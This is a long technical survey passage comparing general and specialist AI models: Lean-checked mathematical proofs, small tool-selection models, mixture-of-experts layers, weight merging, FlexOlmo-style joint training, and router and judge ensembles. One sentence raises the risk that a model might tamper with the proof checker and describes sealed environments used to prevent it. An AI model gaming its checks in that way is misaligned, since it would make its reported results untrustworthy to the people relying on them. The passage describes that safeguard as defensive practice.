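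A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points, a gold-medal result. In 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). General models were then applied to research problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) lists OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, which a mathematician found using Claude Fable 5. *AIProver* (2026) adds OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem.

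These achievements don't allow a direct comparison of specialists and generalists, because the problems were different. AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, allows a better one. In this modular system, the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs in Lean, AlphaProof fills in missing pieces, and other models rank the partial proofs so that the search can build on the best. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The researchers then tested a version with only Gemini and Lean on those nine. It also proved them all, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. Because the researchers chose problems the full system could solve, the test could have made the simple version look worse than it was, but not better.

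Nexus had also settled 44 (9 percent) of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Adamczewski gave the same 492 to general models with Lean, a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30 percent, GPT-5.5 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. Each conjecture they settled cost an average of $6 to $10, and the Nexus team estimated roughly $10 for its own system. But two of these models were two or three months newer than the Gemini model in Nexus, so some of the difference may come from better general models rather than the simpler design.

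*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by holding the model constant. Its system, also called h1, is a simple loop in which a general model edits a proof, receives Lean's error messages and tries again until the proof passes or the budget runs out. On five open Erdős problems, h1 did better than the full Nexus system with the same language model and at comparable cost. On 672 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, h1 solved 598 at about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which plans each proof as a network of smaller results and assigns them to separate agents, needed four runs and about $1.47 per problem to solve 597 with the same model.

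Another test compared h1 with AlphaProof on 100 research problems with known solutions. AlphaProof had solved 50. Running in h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, matched that score with a limit of less than $0.30 per problem and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaProof, because its score comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which ran it without the extra training on each problem.

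Sutton's bitter lesson fits these results well, but human engineering still made a large difference. On the same problems and budget, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in one simple loop but better in h1, because h1 let it use the tools more efficiently. Engineering the model's connection to Lean helped much more than prescribing how to look for a proof.

### A general model with an exact checker

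Lean is itself a specialist, and general models have not replaced it. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, calls one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The conjecture was that on a polyhedron in many dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other along a number of edges that grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of flat faces. Disproving it requires an infinite family of polyhedra and an argument that the distances in it grow too fast. A long argument of that kind can easily contain a mistake that readers miss, but this one passed Lean's checks.

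The checker has two uses in such a system. During the search, its error messages identify the step that failed. At the end, it gives people a reason to believe the result without trusting the model that produced it. Better models may need this feedback less, and OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from a model working in ordinary language. But a better model can't replace the final check in the same way, because a model's approval of its own proof is weak evidence to a reader who doubts the model. The final check also becomes more valuable as models produce more mathematics than people have time to read.

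Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not be what the mathematician meant. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 problems listed as open, it settled eight, but it also "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, because whoever translated the conjecture into Lean had left out a condition. Because a model might also tamper with the checker, Adamczewski let each model work in one sealed environment, compiled its proof in another and ran the final check in a third.

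This combination partly supports the modularity hypothesis. The system is modular, and its exact module, the checker, is essential. But a general model now does the planning and writes the proof, largely replacing the learned specialist that used to sit between the problem and the checker.

### Where specialists still lead

A learned specialist does better at the narrower job of choosing tools. An AI agent at a large company may have more than 10,000 programs it could call, and their descriptions don't all fit in a model's input. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, trained small models to find the right tools. A trained model splits a request such as "book a flight and find a hotel" into steps. For each step, an ordinary search program finds up to 15 candidate tools by matching words, and the model picks one.

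Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate worked examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for plans that led the search program to the right tools and for correct final choices. A request counted as a success only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Maverick had a few examples in its instructions but no special training, and the table gives its best result from several ways of organising the work.

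| Collection of tools | Trained 8-billion model | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 (used in training) | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | 69.0% | 47.9% |
| TaskBench | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Even the smallest model scored 37.6 percent on the first collection, beating its much larger teacher. Training mattered more than size here, because when Zhou and colleagues used Maverick only to split up the requests, it did worse than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The skill also carried over to three collections that the small models had not been trained on.

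The small models had an advantage in the first test because they had trained on 21,361 requests from the same benchmark and could learn its conventions about which tools a request needs. They lost on TaskBench, where the requests also involve several tools but come from unfamiliar domains. A more serious limitation is that the baseline, Maverick, dates from April 2025 and was well behind the frontier when the study came out in October 2026. The study therefore shows that training can make a small model better than an older general model fifty times its size, but it does not show whether a current frontier model would win.

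Chess is a safer example of a specialist beating a general model. Stockfish calculates exactly and examines millions of positions a second, while a language model that picks moves by writing tokens has to do the same work slowly and unreliably. A capable general model asked to win a game would do best to call Stockfish. If it wrote its own chess engine instead, that engine would be another specialist choosing the moves.

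AlphaFold's advantage comes from training on measured protein structures, which give the position of each atom. Text about proteins, though plentiful, contains little of this information. A general model could train on those structures too, but its skill with language would be of limited help with thousands of atomic coordinates. As with chess, it can more easily answer a question about a protein's shape by running the specialist and interpreting the output.

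### The argument from cost

Even if a general model can do everything a specialist does, the specialist may still be worth using because it needs less computation. The smaller of the two models that Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned uses 3 billion parameters for each token. On IOI 2025 it beat the version of NVIDIA's larger model without fine-tuning, which uses 55 billion, and it came within three points of that model on the other two benchmarks. It therefore did about as well with roughly an eighteenth of the computation per token.

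Parameter counts can exaggerate how much computation a smaller model saves. Llama-4-Maverick is a mixture of experts that activates only about 17 billion of its 402 billion parameters for each token. Zhou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about half as much computation per token, even though it has about a fiftieth as many parameters. It also needs far less memory, which matters to a company that wants to run the model on its own machines.

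Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, make an economic case for using small specialist models in routine office work. They propose that small models should only extract the relevant details from a message, while databases and ordinary programs do the rest. Frontier models would write the rules and data formats for this cheap system in advance, so a company would pay to use them once per procedure instead of once per customer.

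A theorem gives a condition under which a modular system beats a single model. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the right answer depends on the order record as well as the message. A model that is given only the message must sometimes be wrong, however good it is. A system that extracts the order number, looks up the record and applies the company's rule is wrong only when the extraction fails, provided the record and the rule are correct. So the modular system is more accurate if its extraction fails less often than the best possible guess from the message alone.

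The theorem is correct, but it compares the modular system with a small model that can't look anything up. It doesn't apply to a frontier model with access to the same database. The theorem is a good reason for a company to keep its facts in a database, but the reasons to put a small model in front of that database, rather than a frontier model, are price, speed and privacy.

Falling prices weaken the financial case for building a specialist. Suppose a company can use a general model for one cent per request, or spend $50,000 to build a specialist that costs a tenth of a cent per request. The specialist saves 0.9 cents per request and pays for itself after about 5.6 million requests. If both per-request prices fall by 90 percent, the specialist is still ten times cheaper to use, but recovering the $50,000 takes about 56 million requests. The company also has to make those requests before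 a better general model comes out and it has to rebuild the specialist.

The price of mathematical proofs has fallen about that quickly. A specially designed Google DeepMind agent solved 66 of the 100 research problems with known solutions, with a limit of $100 per problem. In Moalla and colleagues' simple loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 66 with a limit of $25, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so with less than $9.

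General models have another economic advantage because training for one kind of work often improves others. OpenAI's o3 improved on o1 at contests and also beat it by 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The developer of a general model can spread the cost of training over every domain where people use it, whereas the developer of a contest specialist has to earn back the cost from contests. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that specialists can share this advantage if they specialise in a step that recurs in many domains, such as choosing tools.

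### What predicts the winner

The most durable specialists are exact programs in domains whose rules people can write down completely. Even a larger general model gains more from calling a chess engine or a proof checker than from imitating one. Specialists also remain useful when general training data lacks the necessary information, as with protein structures. But if the missing information is a set of facts that a program can look up, such as a company's orders, giving the general model access to them may make a specialist unnecessary.

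Whether a learned language specialist beats a general model depends mostly on how many requests it handles and how stable the task is. A small trained model is well suited to choosing tools millions of times a month, particularly if the correct choice is easy to define. A general model is better suited to difficult and varied problems, because a new problem may need an idea from any field, including one that a hand-built strategy can rule out.

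However, the cases in which general models overtook specialists come from a narrow set of domains, such as programming and mathematics. Computers can mark programs and Lean proofs automatically, which provides the large number of marked attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The leading developers also compete in these subjects, so a "general" model that wins there has had a great deal of training in the subject, probably more than the specialist's developers could afford. Nobody has invested as much in diagnosing faults in one manufacturer's wind turbines, so a specialist trained on that manufacturer's repair records could keep its lead for much longer than o1-ioi did.

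## Training specialists separately and joining their weights

A turbine manufacturer with a good specialist model for repairs may want to use it alongside specialists that other teams have trained, for example on engineering standards or Danish. It can keep the models separate and send each question to one of them, or join their weights into a single network, which can draw on several specialists within one sentence. Joining them is harder because the parts must exchange internal vectors instead of readable text.

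### The mixture-of-experts layer

Many methods for joining specialists borrow the mixture-of-experts layer. An ordinary transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector on its own. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with $n$ such blocks and a small router. Researchers call the blocks experts, whether or not they have any recognisable expertise. For a token with vector $x$, the output is

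$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. The router is usually a single matrix that turns $x$ into $n$ scores. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores and skips the other experts entirely.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. For the token "gearbox", the router gives the experts scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1. The layer keeps the first and third experts and converts their scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises $e$ to the power of each kept score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The output is 0.73 times the first expert's vector plus 0.27 times the third's. The next layer has its own router and experts, so it might use its second and fourth experts for "gearbox". Either layer might also use a different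 pair for the next word in the sentence.

The number of weights grows with $n$, but the computation per token grows only with $k$. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained models with 14 billion parameters that use about 1 billion for each token, because each layer activates 8 of its 128 experts. After 130 billion tokens of training, a standard model of this kind scored 37.5 on MMLU, compared with 33.0 for a model without experts that used the same number of parameters per token. This design saves computation but not memory, because the machine normally has to hold all 14 billion parameters.

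Large models are also prone to the collapse that Mittal and colleagues saw in small networks, where some modules go unused. Developers usually build load balancing into the training loss as an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 if the tokens and probability are split equally among the experts, and 4 if one expert gets all of both.

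### Why experts that train together are not separate modules

Nothing in this procedure gives an expert a distinct role. The experts and the attention layers adjust to one another at every step, and the usual form of load balancing encourages the router to spread even a single document over many experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, their standard model lost more than 10 points on that subject.

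Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, an open 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. For each of six subjects and languages, they identified the 16 experts most associated with it and switched them off. They counted a group as a module if switching it off harmed performance on its own subject or language more than switching off 16 random experts would, and harmed performance on any other in the comparison at most a third as much.

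Under a strict statistical rule, only the Arabic group passed. Without that group, the model's perplexity on Arabic rose from 8.2 to 49, but its perplexity on English also rose by about half. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Under a looser rule, fixed in advance, the Spanish and mathematics groups also passed, though Spanish did so by only 0.002. These results come from one model, and another might divide more cleanly.

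Developers can also train a model so that it loses less performance when some of its experts are removed. In EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min had the router select one pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to choose from that pool. They balanced the load across many documents, so the penalty no longer pushed tokens from the same document toward different experts. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered scores by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered them by about 3. The researchers describe the full model as matching the standard one, although it scored between 0.8 and 1.9 points lower on four of the five sets of benchmarks and 0.4 points higher on the other.

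### Branch, train and mix

Specialists can also be trained separately from the start. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a general model from Meta, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. In each layer, they put the feed-forward blocks of the three specialists and the original model side by side and added a router. They averaged all the other weights, including attention, then trained the whole network on 80 billion tokens from all the domains. The blocks fit together because the specialists have the same shape and began with the same weights.

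The separate specialists lost much of the original model's general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 58.5, the mathematics specialist 37.1 and the code specialist 29.9. Joining the specialists recovered most of the loss, and the final model did better than the original on world knowledge overall.

The fairest comparison is with a mixture of experts that began as four identical copies of Llama's blocks and trained jointly on all the data. It averaged 47.3, while the branched model averaged 47.9 with slightly less compute. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute this small advantage to efficiency. Separate training runs don't have to keep exchanging updates, so in about the same GPU time the branched model trained on 533 billion tokens, compared with 252 billion for the joint model.

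The final stage also makes the specialists less distinct. The code expert went almost unused without load balancing, but with it became the most heavily used expert for both mathematics and code. The score on one programming test rose from 19.5 to 27.4, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 34.6 to 29.8.

### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

Merging is cheaper still, because it produces one network of the original size and needs no router or further training. The simplest method averages each weight across the specialists. A more general one, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model from each specialist to get a task vector, which records what fine-tuning changed. It then adds the vectors to the base:

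$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. With $\lambda = 1/k$, this is plain averaging.

Suppose a weight is 0.5 in the base model, 0.7 in one specialist and 0.4 in another. The changes are +0.2 and −0.1, and averaging gives 0.55, which suits neither specialist. The TIES method first discards the smallest changes in each task vector, the set of changes that turns the base model into a specialist. For each weight, it then finds whether the remaining changes mainly increase or decrease it, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example it could keep the +0.2 and drop the −0.1.

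These refinements matter less as models grow. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, merged between two and eight specialists made from Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. At the largest size, all four merging methods did about equally well when the base model had already learned to follow instructions.

The choice of base model made a bigger difference. Yadav and colleagues scored each merged model on each task relative to that task's specialist, so a score of 1 means merging lost nothing. With 8-billion-parameter specialists made from the plain base model, the score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. With specialists made from the instruction-following version, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. On unfamiliar kinds of task, merges of eight large specialists often beat a single model trained on all eight kinds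 of task.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from up to nine specialists, at sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The average loss followed

$$L = L_\infty(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

where $N$ is the size of the base model, $k$ is the number of specialists and $b$ is a small constant. The term $L_\infty(N)$ is the loss that merging approaches as $k$ grows, and $A(N)$ sets how much there is to gain on the way. Six specialists gave over 90 percent of the improvement available from nine. A bigger base model helped at any $k$. With all nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.430 at 32 billion.

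The $1/k$ pattern arises because each specialist's change to the weights has a part shared by all the specialists and a part of its own. Averaging keeps the shared part and partly cancels the others, so the extra loss from the individual parts shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. But averaging also gives anything unique to one specialist a weight of only $1/k$, so it should work best when the specialists have learned similar things. The specialists in this study probably had, since five of the nine domains were branches of mathematics and one model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the training solutions for all nine.

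Wang, Gu and colleagues also report that a merged model performs almost as well as one trained on all the domains, and that merging takes a negligible number of GPU-hours. Anyone who doesn't already have the specialists would also need the compute to train them.

Merging can fail completely when specialists move far from the base model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of specialists that had gone through mid-training, a long extra stage of training on domain text. The merged model scored 6.5 across a wide set of benchmarks, compared with 31.3 for the base model. When the specialists skipped mid-training, the merged model scored 36.9.

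### Choosing among adapters made by different people

Averaging combines the specialists equally for every input. A router can instead select the relevant specialists for each input, even if their developers never planned to combine them. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* describes this approach, known as MoErging, as similar to a mixture of experts except that the router is trained after the experts.

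The specialists are often adapters, which keep the base model's weights fixed and add a small correction to some of them. A full correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need 16.8 million numbers. A low-rank adapter stores two thin matrices whose product is the correction. At rank 64, they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3 percent as many. But a correction only works when added to the weights it was trained with, so all the adapters have to share a base model.

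Methods for choosing which specialists to use differ mainly in the data they need. One method trains a classifier on examples from each specialist's training set, which may be impossible if the owners can't share their data. Another compares an embedding of the question (a vector that summarises its meaning) with embeddings of each specialist's training data. Some methods set up the router without training it, while others learn the best mix of specialists for a single task.

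*A Survey on Model MoErging* (2024) reports that researchers rarely compare these methods with one another and often test them in different conditions, so it is hard to tell which is best. Microsoft Research hopes modular models will make it easier to protect private data and remove faulty parts, but notes that some MoErging methods require shared training data and so lose some of these benefits.

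### Joining specialists without pooling their data

A hospital and a newspaper might both want to improve a shared model without sharing their records or archives. Branch-Train-MiX doesn't allow this, because its last stage trains on everyone's data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) solved the problem by training every specialist alongside the same frozen model.

1. Each data owner takes a public model with 7 billion parameters and places a second copy of the feed-forward block beside the original in every layer.
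2. The owner trains only the new block and its row of the router matrix. The original block and the attention layers stay frozen, so the new block learns to work alongside them.
3. To join the specialists, a developer puts all the new blocks next to the public one and stacks the router rows into one matrix.

The owners' blocks are trained separately, but they work together when joined because each was trained within the same surrounding model. Each block's row in the router starts as the average embedding of documents from its owner's data, which helps the router send similar text to that block.

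Shi and colleagues tested this with public datasets standing in for private ones. They joined the public model with specialists in mathematics, code and educational text, and the result averaged 46.7 without any joint training. A little router training on public text that resembled the owners' data raised the score to 47.8. The joined model scored only 38.8 when the specialists had not trained alongside the frozen block.

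Morrison and colleagues adapted this method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. In their version, called BAR, the shared layers could no longer all stay frozen. A tool-use specialist scored 20.3 on tool use with those layers frozen and 46.4 when it could also change the layers that read and write tokens, because tool calls need new special tokens. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had to unfreeze attention as well. To join the specialists, they averaged the shared layers that had changed and then trained a router.

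The table compares the average scores of separately trained parts with those of one model trained on all the data or domains. Scores in different rows come from different tests, except that the second and third rows describe the same FlexOlmo model.

| Study | Trained separately | Trained together | What was equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 47.3 | Training compute, approximately |
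| Shi and colleagues, four experts | 47.8 | 46.3 | Training compute |
| Shi and colleagues, four experts | 47.8 | 51.5 | Training data |
| Shi and colleagues, three experts | 52.8 | 49.8 | Training compute |
| Morrison and colleagues | 49.1 | 50.5 | Domains and stages of training |

At equal training compute, separate training did slightly better each time. But in the second row, the jointly trained model was trained on only half the data. When it was trained on all the data, with twice the compute, it scored 3.7 points higher than the separately trained model. A developer who is allowed to pool the data and has the extra compute is therefore better off pooling it, and the modular method is most valuable to organisations that can't.

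The first three rows also compare one mixture of experts with another, so they test separate training more than they test modules against an undivided network. The last two rows do use an undivided network, but it needs much less computation to run. FlexOlmo with three experts uses about 2.5 times as much computation per token as the undivided network. BAR gets its score by running all five of its blocks for every token, which gives up most of the computational saving that mixtures of experts were meant to provide. With only three blocks active, its score drops to 36.8.

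Morrison and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which BAR scores 49.1 and a retrained single model scores 47.8. However, the single model had no mid-training, while BAR's mathematics and code specialists did.

Full-size blocks also take up a lot of memory when many groups contribute. *FlexMoRE* (2026), which grew out of a Danish project to pool national expertise, replaces most of them with low-rank adapters of different sizes. According to *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that led FlexOlmo, the best version beats a system of full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Specialists for reasoning need higher ranks than specialists for factual knowledge. But whenever the router picks an adapter, the full-size block it modifies has to run too.

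### Adding, replacing and removing specialists

The case for modularity is stronger when a system needs to be changed. Morrison and colleagues added specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety one at a time. Adding code raised the code score from 20.2 to 48.1, and adding safety raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. The mathematics score ended at 56.2, slightly below the 57.9 it had reached when mathematics was the only specialist.

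Replacing the code specialist with one trained on newer data, with added reinforcement learning, raised the joined model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9. No other category fell by more than half a point.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that adding specialists does not degrade existing domains, but their chat results contradict this. The chat score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in the final BAR model. Retraining a single model lowered it less, to 43.2. BAR may degrade chat because it averages the attention layers that its specialists have changed, so each new specialist can alter layers that all the others use.

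BAR saves the most training when changes come one at a time. A developer who adds ten domains one after another and retrains on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 domains' worth of data. With BAR, the developer processes ten domains' worth, plus a small sample for the router after each change. If all ten domains are ready at once, most of this saving disappears.

Updating part of a network is harder when its experts were trained together. Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned 32 of EMO's 128 experts as a separate model, then put them back. The full model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts had on their own.

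FlexOlmo allows the cleanest removal of an owner's documents because only one block and its router row are trained on them. Deleting that block and row removes the documents' direct influence on the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the news specialist, the model got worse at writing news and performed about the same on unrelated tasks. But deletion does not remove facts that also appear in the public data or in another owner's documents.

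Deleting an expert from Branch-Train-MiX gives no such guarantee, because the final stage trains the whole network on all the data. To remove a specialist from a BAR model, a developer would have to average the shared layers again without it, then retrain the router on data that excludes its domain.

While a specialist remains in the model, some of its training text can leak out. Shi and colleagues prompted FlexOlmo with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and sampled ten continuations of each. FlexOlmo reproduced a nearly exact continuation for 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 1.6 percent for the mathematics specialist alone and 0.1 percent for a model not trained on them. An owner with sensitive records would therefore need further protection, such as differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

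### The need for a common ancestor

In all these methods, the specialists start from one shared model or train around one, because the positions in a network's internal vectors have no fixed meaning. If two networks learn from scratch, the 12th number in a vector might respond to dates in one and to verbs in the other. Both networks can work well, but averaging their weights mixes unrelated functions. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging networks with separate training histories caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. Some methods reorder one network's units to match the other's before merging, but the large merging studies avoid the problem by starting from a shared base model.

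In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) split a language model with 12 layers and 1.3 billion parameters into a lower and an upper half and trained the halves separately. When joined, they had a perplexity of 38.9. Training each half with a small frozen model standing in for the other half lowered this to 20.3. Using different training data for each half improved it to 19.3, but a model trained as a whole reached 15.0.

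The halves matched the ordinary model only after they were trained separately for longer and then trained together. The total, including the frozen model, was 285.0 quintillion operations, compared with 268.4 quintillion for the ordinary model. The method uses less computation only if at least three training runs reuse the same frozen model.

The ancestor therefore serves as an interface in Parnas's sense, because it has to stay the same while the other parts change. Teams can choose their own data and timetable, but they must all start from the same base model. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading BAR's original model currently means retraining every specialist.

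## Choosing among models and merging their answers

Models from different companies are rarely built from the same base model, and most companies keep the weights of their best models secret. A developer can still combine such models through their answers, without access to their weights, because nearly all of them read and write text. The system's owner can also swap in a better model on the day it comes out.

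### Routing, voting and synthesis

Suppose a law firm pays for access to three models. A router could read each question and send it to one of them, so the firm pays for one answer plus a small routing cost. In a cascade, the cheapest model answers first, and a stronger one takes over only if that answer looks doubtful, for example because the cheapest model gives different answers when asked the same question five times.

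The firm could also have all three models answer the question separately and then take the most common answer. This works for a date or a sum of money but not for a ten-page memo, since no two memos will match.

For longer answers, the firm can give the panel's work to another model, usually called a judge. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The panel models answer at the same time, without seeing one another's work.
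2. The judge compares the answers and lists where they agree, where they conflict, what only some of them cover and what they all seem to have missed.
3. A final call to a model turns this analysis into a single answer.

A panel of three therefore takes five calls, and the user waits for the slowest member. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, uses a router to decide whether a request needs a panel, and sends simple questions to one fast model.

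### The ceiling on choosing an answer

Routers, votes and cascades all return an answer that one of the models wrote. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this fact to calculate their maximum accuracy. If β is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model in the pool fails, then the system must fail on those questions too. Its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, however well it chooses.

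An oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a right answer if there is one, would reach this ceiling. Choosing among models can therefore improve on the best single model by at most the share of questions that model gets wrong minus β, the share that every model gets wrong. In one of Chen's tests, the best model failed on 16.4 percent of questions and every model failed on 5.2 percent, so choosing could add at most 11.2 percentage points.

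Developers often judge whether models complement each other by measuring how strongly each pair's errors correlate. Chen proves that these correlations don't determine β when there are three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C face four equally common types of question. The table shows which models fail on each type in two pools.

| Type of question | Odd pool | Even pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
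| 2 | B | A and C |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | none |

In both pools, each model fails half the time and any two models fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their errors were independent. Every statistic about pairs is therefore the same in both pools. But in the odd pool the number of errors is always one or three, so β is 1/4 and the ceiling is 75 percent. In the even pool it is always zero or two, so β is 0 and the ceiling is 100 percent.

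A high ceiling can still be hard to reach. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote scores 75 percent in the odd pool but only 25 percent in the even pool, where two of the three models are usually wrong.

Chen measured β for pools of up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the two MATH tests contain competition problems.

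| Test | Models | Questions | All-wrong rate β | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 79 | 12.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | about 0 | about 100% |

These rates are based on small counts. There were only 17 MATH-500 questions and five programming problems that no model solved. Removing models from the pool can't raise the ceiling, because the questions that every model got wrong would remain unsolved.

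On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model in the pool would be wrong on 2.1 percent of questions, less than half the real rate. The prediction was accurate for pools of two and got steadily worse as Chen added models. Some questions seem to be ones that every model gets wrong, so a bigger pool helps less than the correlations suggest.

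The GPQA results depend heavily on the question format. When a question has four options, a model that doesn't know the answer can guess, and at least one of 52 models will probably guess correctly. No router can predict which model that will be, so the ceiling of 100 percent overstates what routing could achieve. Without the options, the same questions produced the highest all-wrong rate in the table. Five models graded those answers by majority vote. The all-wrong rate would have been 3.8 percent if one approval were enough to count an answer as correct, and 24.1 percent if all five had to approve.

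β also depends on how much the models may think. Chen left out versions built for long reasoning, and the best single model scored 83.6 percent on MATH-500. But according to Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, the older GPT-5 scored 99 percent on MATH-500 with its maximum reasoning budget. A model that misses about five of 500 questions probably solves most of the 17 that defeated Chen's whole pool. A company would therefore have to measure β on its own questions, with the models set up as it plans to use them.

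### Why a judge can exceed the ceiling

Chen's proof assumes that the system returns one member's answer, so it doesn't cover a judge that writes a new one. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), about a coordinator that the Japanese company sells, gives an example of such a judge answering a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The question was about a battle in the computer game *Heroes of Might & Magic III*. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the wrong defence statistic, and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A router would have had only these two wrong answers to choose from, but a second copy of Gemini, acting as judge, combined the correct part of each attempt and reached the right answer.

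We can extend Chen's calculation to cover this case. Let $r$ be the judge's accuracy on questions that at least one member got right, and $s$ its accuracy on questions that they all got wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,s$$

For a router, $s$ is 0. With the MATH-500 figure for β, a judge that correctly answers 15 percent of the questions every member got wrong adds only 0.8 points. If the same judge gets wrong 5 percent of the questions that some member had answered correctly, it loses 4.7 points. So when each question has a single right answer, the judge's ability to recognise that answer matters much more than its ability to write a better one.

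Research reports are different because almost every report is partly right. If one report covers 20 of the points a reader needs and another covers 10 that the first missed, a judge can combine all 30 in a single report.

### How close routers come to an oracle

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the benefit of perfect routing. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, then calculated the score of an oracle that sends every question to the model most likely to solve it. On average, the oracle made 54 percent fewer errors than the best single model for each benchmark. Alternatively, it could match that model's accuracy at 85 percent lower cost.

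Calculations of this kind easily overstate the gain. If two models each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving a question and each tries once, an oracle that counts the better result scores 75 percent, even though sending the question to either model would give only 50. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this bias, which would otherwise have inflated accuracy by up to 8.7 percent.

Their figure of 54 percent is still easy to misread, because it gives benchmarks with few errors left the same weight as the others. On a set of C++ programming problems, accuracy rose from 95.1 to 99.3 percent, cutting errors by 86 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, accuracy rose from 40.8 to 49.0 percent, cutting errors by 14 percent. Average accuracy across all 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4 to 88.8 percent. Fowler and colleagues also report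 an 82 percent reduction in errors, but this assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing and picks the best of many attempts.

The oracle is an upper limit because it knows how likely each model is to succeed. Real routers have to predict this from the question. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best scored 90.6 percent, while the best single model scored 90.1, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. Two others did worse than the single model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, read a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the same model.

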